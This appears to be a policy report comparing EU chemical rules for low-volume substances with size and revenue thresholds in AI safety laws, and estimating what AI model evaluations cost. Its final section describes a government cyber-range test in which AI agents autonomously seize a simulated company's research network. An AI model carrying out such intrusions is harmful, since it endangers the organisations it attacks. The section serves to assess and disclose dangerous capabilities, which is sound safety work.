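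| Chromosome damage | None, unless the bacterial test is positive | 10 tonnes |
| Organ damage from repeated exposure | None | 10 tonnes |
| Harm to fertility or unborn children | None | 10 tonnes (screening study) |
| Build-up in living things | Estimate from how the substance divides between a fat-like solvent and water | 100 tonnes |
| Cancer | Only the hint from the bacterial test | Over 1,000 tonnes, in some cases |

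The bacterial test, known as the Ames test, counts how many bacteria mutate when they are exposed to the substance. It can flag carcinogens that damage genes, but it can't flag those that act in other ways, such as by disturbing hormones, and it doesn't detect harm to reproduction. Thalidomide, the sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects around 1960, was hardly poisonous in a single dose, so a test for acute toxicity would have suggested it was safe.

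Even this short list has an exemption, since older substances that meet none of the Annex III criteria need only physicochemical data. Companies have rarely used it. At the end of 2019, ECHA's database held 9,520 substances registered at 1–10 tonnes, and only 256 (2.7%) had physicochemical data alone. The rest had a full Annex VII registration. The exemption, which lawmakers negotiated in 2005, therefore explains little of what regulators don't know about low-volume chemicals, and most of the gap comes from tests that Annex VII doesn't require.

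Of those 9,520 substances, 3,520 are also registered above 10 tonnes, so someone should already have supplied more data on them. The gap is mainly in the 5,744 substances that have a full Annex VII registration but that nobody has registered at a higher volume.

A missing test matters because many legal protections depend on the result. Once a substance is classed as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR), EU law bans its sale to the general public, on its own or in mixtures, above a set concentration. Employers must replace carcinogens and mutagens where they can and otherwise use closed systems if technically possible. Toys generally may not contain CMR substances. These rules apply at any tonnage, but only if someone has identified the hazard. A company could legally sell five tonnes a year of an unrecognised reproductive toxicant in a household spray, and its customers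 would have no warning.

Persistent chemicals can go undetected in the same way. Companies check whether a substance is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) as part of the chemical safety assessment, which REACH does not require below 10 tonnes. The European Commission used estimates that screening would flag 2.7% of substances as possible PBTs and that closer study would confirm about a fifth of those. If both rates hold for the 5,744 substances, screening would flag about 155, of which about 31 would be confirmed as PBTs. These figures are rough because the confirmation rate comes from a 2002 study of high-volume chemicals.

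### How many CMR substances are unrecognised?

The Commission counted 294 CMR substances registered at 1–10 tonnes, of which 163 were carcinogenic, 45 mutagenic and 167 toxic to reproduction, with some in more than one group. The count includes only substances with already recognised hazards, so it omits any that nobody has studied. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) explains that registrants must submit all the relevant information they have, including studies that their tonnage band does not require. An old animal study can therefore reveal a reproductive toxicant even in the lowest band.

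The distribution of known CMR substances is consistent with many having gone unnoticed. They make up 5.9% of the substances that also have a registration above 10 tonnes (209 of 3,520), but only 1.5% of those registered solely at 1–10 tonnes (85 of 5,744). If the true share were 5.9% in both groups, the second group would contain about 340 CMR substances, roughly 250 of them unrecognised.

That number is probably too high, because high-volume chemicals include many oil-refinery products that regulators class as carcinogenic, and some makers have dropped hazardous low-volume substances rather than register them. But it is unlikely to be zero. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018), a 2014 study for the Commission by the British consultancy RPA estimated that the lowest band would contain over 100 substances with unrecognised carcinogenic, mutagenic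 or reprotoxic (CMR) properties.

### What safety reports on known CMR substances would cost

The Commission had until June 2014 to review the safety-report exemption for CMR substances. In 2013 it said it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to propose a change. Its review appeared in October 2020, more than six years late. By then the last registration deadline had passed, so the Commission could use ECHA's records of real companies and substances instead of simulated ones.

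The proposed duty would not require new toxicity studies in most cases. Companies would assess risks with the hazard data they already had, and if those data did not establish a safe level of exposure, the aim would be to eliminate exposure. These are the average costs per substance:

| Part of the safety assessment | Registered only at 1–10 tonnes | Also registered above 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
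| General information on the substance | €175 | €175 |
| More detailed study summaries | €550 | €550 |
| Hazard assessment | €225 | €0 |
| Screening for PBT properties | €750 | €0 |
| Exposure and risk in each use | €11,506 | €8,400 |
| Communication with users | €6,034 | €6,063 |
| Extended safety data sheet | €930 | €720 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the cost comes from finding out how customers use the substance and what exposure results. The European Commission deliberately estimated this cost on the high side. For half of the substances, it assumed every use would need its own assessment, although one assessment can often cover several uses.

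The cost per substance averaged €16,951 across all 294 substances, with a median of €11,943 and a range from €888 to €293,000. The total was just under €5 million, of which makers and importers would pay €3.2 million and their customers €1.8 million. These figures exclude the further studies needed when PBT screening raises a concern. Those studies would cost an average of €29,000 per substance and be needed for 2.7% of substances, adding less than €70,000 in total for the 85 substances registered only at 1–10 tonnes.

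### Would the reports be worth €5 million?

The Commission argued mainly that the reports would save work for companies that use CMR substances. These companies already have to assess the risks under laws on worker safety, products and waste, often with only general advice from the supplier. RPA estimated that this costs each user €1,500 to €3,500 per substance and use. A proper safety report from the supplier would spare users from working out the same information separately.

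The Commission divided the €5 million by the 3,952 users who it calculated would have to contribute to new assessments, and got €1,261 each. Since this is less than €1,500, it concluded that the duty was economically justified. At another point the review gives the number of users as 9,918, which would reduce the cost to about €500 each.

This comparison is too generous, because a supplier's report would not replace all of a user's work. An employer still has to check its own ventilation, equipment and working practices. If the user's work costs €1,500, the low estimate, the report would have to save 84% of that work to cover its cost. At €2,500 it would have to save about half, and at €3,500 only 36%. The conclusion is plausible but depends on RPA's figures, which are based on expert judgement.

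The second argument concerned health. The Commission valued a premature death at €4.25 million and a case of cancer at €410,000, based on estimates of what people would pay to avoid them. At those values, the duty would pay for itself if it prevented two premature deaths or 13 cancers. Two deaths across 294 substances is one for every 147.

These numbers are low, but the review did not estimate how many deaths or cancers the reports would prevent. In the earlier decision model, p is close to 1 for these substances because the hazard is already known, so the result depends largely on e, the share of the harm that better information would avert. If employers already control exposure well, e could be very small. The European Commission treated the health figures as a supporting argument rather than the central one.

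The Commission also expected benefits that it did not put a price on. Users of the same substance would receive the same safe-handling advice instead of each devising their own measures. Companies would have to consider environmental risks, and the assessment would cover CMR substances in finished articles, which the ban on sales to the public generally does not. Regulators could more easily spot uses that needed a restriction. The Commission called the extension "highly recommendable".

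### Low volume does not mean a small firm

The review also tested an assumption behind much of the sympathy for low-volume relief, namely that it mostly helps small companies. ECHA's records showed 929 companies with CMR registrations at 1–10 tonnes:

| Company size | Companies | Share of companies | Combined cost of the duty | Median cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 766 | 82% | €2,733,400 | €933 |
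| Medium | 79 | 9% | €202,500 | €1,276 |
| Small | 68 | 7% | €229,900 | €1,293 |
| Micro | 16 | 2% | €37,900 | €714 |

Small and micro firms make up only 9% of these companies and would pay about 8% of the makers' and importers' costs. The present exemption therefore saves large companies €2.7 million but saves small and micro firms only about €268,000. If lawmakers were mainly concerned about small firms, they could require the reports and pay these firms' entire share.

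The figures cover only CMR substances, so they may not be typical of all low-volume chemicals. But they are consistent with the 2018 registrations at 1–100 tonnes, most of which also came from large companies. Much of the trade in low-volume CMR substances originates outside the EU. Importers, and agents who register for foreign makers, hold about two-thirds of the registrations for these substances.

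The cost would be modest for most companies, since 95% would pay less than €12,000 in total for all their low-volume CMR substances. One exception is a small firm with an estimated bill of €38,000 to €103,000.

The costs would be hardest to bear for a company that is the only registrant of a substance. For older substances registered only at 1–10 tonnes, makers and importers would pay about €13,100 on average. The maker in the earlier example, which earns €4,000 a year from its product, would need another 3.3 years of profit to pay that. The European Commission could not determine what cost would make a maker withdraw, so it did not rule out losing some substances. These are known CMR substances, so some withdrawals would remove a real danger, but others would deprive users of an ingredient they had been handling safely.

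### Why Britain reached a different conclusion

Britain inherited the duty to review this exemption when it copied REACH. Its review, *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023), applied the unit costs from the Commission's report to the British database. It found 262 CMR substances at 1–10 tonnes, 56 of them only in that band. A safety assessment would cost £17,185 for each of the 56 and about £13,500 for each of the others, for a total of £3.7 million.

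Britain faced similar costs per substance and proposed no change, partly because the government was already redesigning its registration requirements. According to the review, it was premature to settle one part of them separately.

The two reviews also treated benefits differently. The British review declined to calculate how many deaths or cancers the reports would have to prevent, because no data linked the extra reports to fewer illnesses. It described possible benefits for workers, businesses and the environment, but did not weigh them against the £3.7 million cost. It also noted that the benefits might be limited if they came only from the 56 substances that had no safety report. Reports for those 56 would cost less than £1 million, so a narrower duty could have addressed the clearest gap for about a quarter of the cost.

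The British objection is fair, since a break-even figure is not evidence that anyone will benefit. But a lack of data on benefits does not show that the exemption is harmless, and its effect on health was still unmeasured after both reviews.

### The search for unknown hazards

Safety reports on known CMR substances would do little to reveal unrecognised ones. A duty that applied only after classification might even discourage companies from looking for hazards, because a company with a worrying test result would have to pay for a safety report and would probably lose customers too. To find more hazards, regulators would have to require more tests, an option the Commission also hired RPA to study.

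The first of RPA's four studies, in 2012, set out a method and some initial options. The next two, described in RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*, examined the costs and benefits in more detail. For the third, RPA built a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The model estimated how many hazardous substances each set of tests would detect, how much disease and environmental damage regulators could then prevent, and what registration would cost individual companies. The fourth study, in 2020, used ECHA's registration records instead of simulated substances and supplied the CMR figures for the Commission's review.

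The second study compared six ways of asking for more information, either by adding tests from the 10-tonne list or by narrowing the Annex III exemption. The benefits exceeded the costs for all six, but the benefit-cost ratios were too similar to identify a best option. The European Commission warned that the study might have underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits to users. The third study looked at five options, as well as abolishing the Annex III exemption and requiring safety reports for known or expected CMR substances. It found that every option would give better value than the existing requirements.

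In the second study, RPA also estimated that safety reports for the 100 or more unrecognised CMR substances would bring a net benefit of about €16.4 million. Much of this came from making it easier for users to comply with other laws on CMR substances, rather than from preventing disease. The estimate also assumes that someone identifies these substances, which is the expensive part.

The tests that REACH adds at 10 tonnes cost €65,400 per substance, based on German averages from 2004. Running them on all 5,744 substances registered only at 1–10 tonnes would cost roughly €376 million, 75 times as much as the safety reports on known CMR substances. If 100 of the 5,744 are unrecognised CMR substances and the tests find them all, each discovery would cost €3.8 million. If there are 250, each would cost €1.5 million. Both figures are below the €4.25 million that the Commission used as the value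 of preventing one premature death.

The real cost per discovery could be higher, since the 10-tonne tests include only a screening study for reproductive toxicity and no cancer study. It could also be lower, because companies already have some of the data and can use computer models to decide which substances to test first. RPA's options were also mostly less ambitious than the full 10-tonne list. The same tests would reveal other hazards, such as damage to the liver or kidneys. The calculation shows that a high total cost is not enough reason to reject testing all 5,744 substances, though it doesn't settle whether they should be tested.

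In 2018 the European Commission chose none of the options. It first wanted to know whether SMEs in the lowest tonnage band could afford to provide more data and still compete and innovate. The concern was reasonable for new tests, which cost far more than safety reports. But a subsidy for small firms would also address it, without excusing the large companies that hold most of the registrations.

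### Where the REACH revision stands

The Commission published its 2020 review alongside a new chemicals strategy, in which it promised to revise REACH. The measures under consideration included more data on low-volume chemicals. The Commission postponed the revision several times and completed a first version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it that month. On 27 April 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Roswall argued that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law.

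Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that chemical industry groups, which had raised concerns about global competitiveness, supported the decision, while civil society groups opposed it. Roswall said the Commission would simplify the existing rules without lowering standards.

The Commission can still change the annexes of REACH through comitology, a procedure in which it adopts technical amendments without putting a new law through Parliament. The National Law Review expected that this could include higher data requirements for low tonnage bands. As of 1 September 2026, the Commission had not made clear which amendments it would pursue, according to Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

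Of the two possible reforms, the one the Commission recommended is harder to adopt. Requiring safety reports for known CMR substances would cost about €5 million, but it would mean amending Article 14 in the main text of REACH, which cannot happen without a legislative proposal. New tests for low-volume chemicals could cost many times more, and the Commission has never settled on a set of them, yet it could add them by amending Annex VII.

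### How the United States closed its exemption to PFAS

In the United States, EPA has excluded one group of chemicals from low-volume relief. A company normally has to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Since 1995, a company that plans to make no more than 10 tonnes a year has been able to apply instead for a low-volume exemption, which EPA reviews in 30 days. Neither procedure requires a standard set of toxicity tests, so the exemption mainly reduces the time EPA has to examine the chemical.

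Several hundred PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) reached the market this way. PFAS are used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. Many of them, or the substances they turn into, barely break down in nature, and some have been linked to cancer and other diseases. A yearly volume limit is especially unsuitable for such chemicals because they accumulate. If a company releases five tonnes a year of a substance that never breaks down, 200 tonnes will be in the environment after 40 years.

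In April 2021 EPA announced that it expected to refuse new low-volume exemptions for PFAS because 30 days was too little time to assess such complex substances properly. It also asked companies to give up the exemptions they already had. In December 2024 EPA finalized a rule that made PFAS and certain other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals ineligible for the exemption.

EPA can apply the PFAS exclusion without waiting for toxicity tests, because a chemical's structure shows whether it belongs to the group. This makes the exclusion cheap to administer, and companies know in advance whether their chemicals qualify for the exemption. But it may deny the exemption to some less harmful PFAS. It also depends on experience with similar chemicals, which took decades to accumulate for PFAS. A new chemical with an unfamiliar structure and an unknown hazard could still qualify.

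## How do AI laws lighten duties for smaller developers?

The EU gives small AI companies simpler paperwork, lower fees and lower maximum fines, but still requires them to evaluate powerful models. California and New York go further by exempting developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less from publishing a safety framework or their assessments of catastrophic risk, even if they used as much training compute as a much larger company. The main federal bill of 2026 bases its threshold on a combination of revenue and AI spending.

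Lawmakers have given three kinds of reason for lightening smaller developers' duties. The first, cost proportionality, is that small companies cannot afford the duties. The second, risk proportionality, is that smaller developers pose less risk. The third is that heavy duties would shield large companies from competition. This concern resembles the European Commission's worry that testing costs would hold back new chemicals.

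### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's relief for SMEs concerns high-risk systems, AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Their makers must write technical documentation, run a quality management system (internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) and put the product through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law. Article 11 lets SMEs simplify the documentation. Article 17 scales the quality management system to the company's size, and Article 63, as adopted in 2024, lets micro-enterprises simplify parts of it further. Article 62 reduces conformity assessment fees in proportion to an SME's size and market.

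Article 99 lowers the maximum fines for SMEs. The maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is normally €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, it is whichever is lower, so an SME with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 instead of €15 million.

The AI Act lightens duties for smaller companies mainly because they are less able to pay. Article 99 requires penalties to take account of SMEs' "economic viability". Recital 146 describes the quality management system as one of the most costly obligations and says that simplifying it for micro-enterprises would cut their costs "without affecting the level of protection". The Commission made almost the same claim about low-volume chemicals in 2003, but it is more plausible for the AI Act, because a small company can write a shorter document while its product must still meet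 the same requirements. REACH omits tests at low volumes, so nobody collects the information.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extended several relief measures for SMEs to small mid-caps, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission's original proposal specifically mentioned simplified documentation and the special treatment on fines. Under the SME rule on fines, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €150 million would be €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

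The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision. SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps get priority access, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The sandbox can make compliance easier without removing any requirements.

ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, welcomed the Omnibus in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). It had told policymakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. The amendments also postponed many of those duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the delay helps large companies too.

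The relief for high-risk systems does not change who must evaluate a general-purpose model. A provider above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations normally owes evaluations under Article 55, regardless of its size. The lower cap on fines doesn't apply to these providers either. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, sets their maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no exception for SMEs. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined €15 million for skipping an evaluation.

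### The Code of Practice

Recital 109 of the AI Act calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply with the rules on general-purpose models without excessive cost. The Code of Practice for these models, which providers can sign to show that they meet their duties, offers only modest relief on systemic risk. SMEs and small mid-caps may be exempt from some reporting commitments. This follows Article 56 of the Act, under which reporting should reflect a signatory's size and capacity.

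A small signatory must still evaluate its model for systemic risks and must normally bring in independent outside evaluators. If it has difficulty bringing them in, it can ask the AI Office for support or resources, though the Code does not guarantee either.

The Code's main exceptions to outside evaluation apply to signatories of every size. A provider doesn't need outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception resembles the REACH rule that lets companies use data from a similar substance. This exception could help a small developer whose model is well behind the most advanced ones. But the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it may not have if the model is a competitor's and closed.

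### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the bill text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Developers of covered models would have had to adopt safety protocols before training and assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm. The bill would have exempted models below either threshold from these duties entirely, rather than setting simpler ones.

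The bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presented the cost threshold as protection for start-ups, since the vast majority would never train such an expensive model. This argument is partly about ability to pay, and a training budget is a fairly good sign of that, because a developer that can spend $100 million on computing can probably afford safety work.

The site also made an argument about competition, noting that SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and avoid price discrimination, so that start-ups had the same opportunities as larger rivals. Such a rule helps small developers without reducing the evidence they have to provide.

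A cost threshold becomes more lenient as computing gets cheaper. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the same money. The bill could therefore cover a model trained one year but not an equally capable model trained the next.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a model's cost was a poor guide to its risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

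### Which duties start at $500 million?

After the veto, Newsom requested a report, and in it Bommasani and colleagues called for duties that match both risk and resources. The case for considering both is that regulators most need evidence on dangerous models, but they get none from a duty the developer can't carry out. The report still opposed general thresholds based on the developer.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with the companies that control it or that it controls, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

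The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definitions. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In the table, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means only those above the revenue line.

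| Duty or penalty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | Large |
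| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large | Large |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | Large | No such duty |
| File an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large |
| Civil penalty for violations | Large, up to $1 million each | Large, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |

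Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A safety framework describes how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, assesses its models for them, and uses the results in deciding whether to release a model.

Developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from almost every duty connected with dangerous-capability evaluations. They don't have to run any, and if they do, they can keep the results private. They must publish which languages their models support, but not whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

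Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents, but unlike larger developers, they face no civil penalty under either law if they fail to do so.

Unlike companies under REACH, even large AI developers have no fixed list of tests to run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites xAI, which complies with a bare-bones framework. California has no realistic way to demand more detail.

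A developer with a small budget could publish a short framework that describes only a few tests, which weakens the argument that smaller developers could not afford the same duties. The developer would then have to follow the framework and publish summaries of the results, so the public would at least know how little it had tested.

### Why California chose a revenue line

One of SB 53's stated aims is to warn of risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This combines two reasons for lighter duties, that smaller companies are less able to pay and that companies behind the frontier pose less risk. But the compute threshold is already meant to exclude companies behind the frontier, and the revenue threshold only matters for developers that have crossed it. Being behind the frontier is therefore not a good reason to exempt developers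 below the revenue threshold.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies. This makes the revenue line a measure of ability to pay. The legislature also recognised that smaller companies' models might in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

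An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. According to the committee, lawmakers raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, its duties can also take effect late for a fast-growing company. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not need a safety framework until January 2028, however powerful the models it released in 2027.

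SB 53 also addresses competition by calling for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would widen access to computing power for research and innovation. Work on the plan starts only if the state funds it. Like SB 1047's pricing rules, the cluster would help smaller developers without excusing them from safety duties.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York then adopted California's definitions, which made the two states' laws easier to follow together but replaced the spending threshold with one based on revenue. Under the amended act, developers' care should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but revenue is a poor measure of that scale.

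### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Only large developers would have needed a safety framework and audits by licensed outside organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million.

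On 23 July the two representatives introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties |
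|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and fee, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

All three tiers apply only to developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. At the top tier, the outside organisation also judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

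The federal bill's revenue threshold for large developers is far lower than California's. A company with revenue of exactly $500 million a year for three years would have a total of $1.5 billion, 30 times the federal minimum, but would still count as small in California. The federal bill lightens smaller developers' duties but still makes every frontier developer liable for civil penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation.

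The bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in these areas. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill, its tiers could replace the $500 million threshold in both states.

The sponsors justified the tiers mostly by risk. Obernolte wanted to focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

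Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. However, the official could only raise them. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the official could not bring that developer under the law.

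### A developer with huge compute and little revenue

Suppose a laboratory has 200 employees and has raised $4 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. Over three years it has spent $1.5 billion on AI development, including $300 million on computing for a single model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its total revenue over that time is $10 million. If it releases the model, its duties depend heavily on whether the law counts compute, spending or revenue:

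| Law or bill | What decides the heavier duties | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute | Full evaluation duties if it sells in the EU |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute and training cost | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, original version | Compute and training cost | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, amended version | Compute and revenue | Basic model report and incident reports |
| SB 53 | Compute and revenue | Basic model report and incident reports |
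| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compute and revenue | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compute, spending and revenue | Transparency and incident reports |

The laboratory has so few staff and so little turnover that it could count as an SME in the EU, as long as no investor's stake is large enough for that investor's finances to be included with the laboratory's. It might then report less to the AI Office, but it would still have to evaluate the model.

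If the laboratory uses the model only internally, it has even fewer duties under California law. Developers must publish a model report only once they make the model available to others, and only large developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The laboratory would normally report to the state only after a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody was hurt.

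*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. The company was reportedly worth $32 billion and had a website of about 320 words. This shows how valuable an AI company can become while disclosing very little, though not that the company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

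The Canary Institute welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a fix because transparency and incident reports would be due at any level of revenue, though DLA Piper had described the earlier draft as already requiring both from all frontier developers. The change closes only part of the gap. The laboratory in the example has spent enough to count as large, but its revenue is $40 million too low, so it would be exempt from the safety framework, audit and registration requirements. Its transparency report would have to cover any risk assessments made under its safety framework, but it wouldn't have to write one.

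This laboratory still has about $2.5 billion, so inability to pay is a weak reason to exempt it. Protecting competition is a somewhat better reason, since the laboratory may be challenging much larger companies. But a company that has raised $4 billion from investors is not the kind of start-up that lawmakers usually say they want to protect.

The best argument for the exemption is that a company with almost no revenue probably has few customers, so fewer people can misuse its model. Revenue would then be a rough measure of exposure, as tonnage is under REACH. But it is a worse measure than tonnage, because a laboratory can release an open-weight model to millions of people and earn nothing, while a company that gives away 100 tonnes of a chemical still has to count all 100. Someone could also steal a low-revenue laboratory's model, or the model could cause harm while the laboratory uses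 it internally.

Among frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test exempts only those with very low revenue. Counting a developer as large if it met either the spending test or the revenue test would cover these developers, but it would also add duties for companies that had spent much less. Keeping only the spending test would avoid that, because every developer it added would have spent at least $1 billion.

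## What does evaluating an AI model cost, and who can pay?

Running an automated test on one more AI model usually costs between a few dollars and about $10,000. Building the test and paying experts to run and check it can cost far more. A developer that has spent $100 million on training can easily afford all of it. A developer that has spent $1 million on its model could pay for the automated tests, but a full evaluation might cost more than a quarter of that amount.

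### Running automated tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The expensive ones test agents, meaning models that work through many steps with software tools. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of a company that hosts AI models, gives these costs for testing one model once:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Cost |
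|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require research and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research engineering problems | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but a test of hacking skill uses computing in the same way. Much of the range in cost comes from the models' prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

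The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran nine models through nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. A few expensive models raise that average. Using eight benchmarks from the same leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 per agent tested.

The most capable models are getting more expensive to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling, but overall benchmarking costs were rising because developers wanted to test larger models that reason at greater length. A full run of one popular index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that produces the index, reported in September that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5.

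One run per task is also too few for a safety test. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each try, a single run would miss this ability 90% of the time, and eight runs would miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The tester needs 22 runs to bring the chance of a miss below 10%, whereas an attacker can keep trying. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for one run.

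### Building a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network called Zero Energy, where an AI agent has to take control of the company's research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total.

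Building the network took much more work. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If we assume this took five specialists at $20,000 a month each, the network cost $500,000, about 250 times as much as the 12 runs. If AISI used it to test 50 models, that would be $10,000 per model.

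Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks in this test, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Adding human defenders or attackers would mean paying people for every run, so $168 is a poor guide to the cost of a more realistic test.

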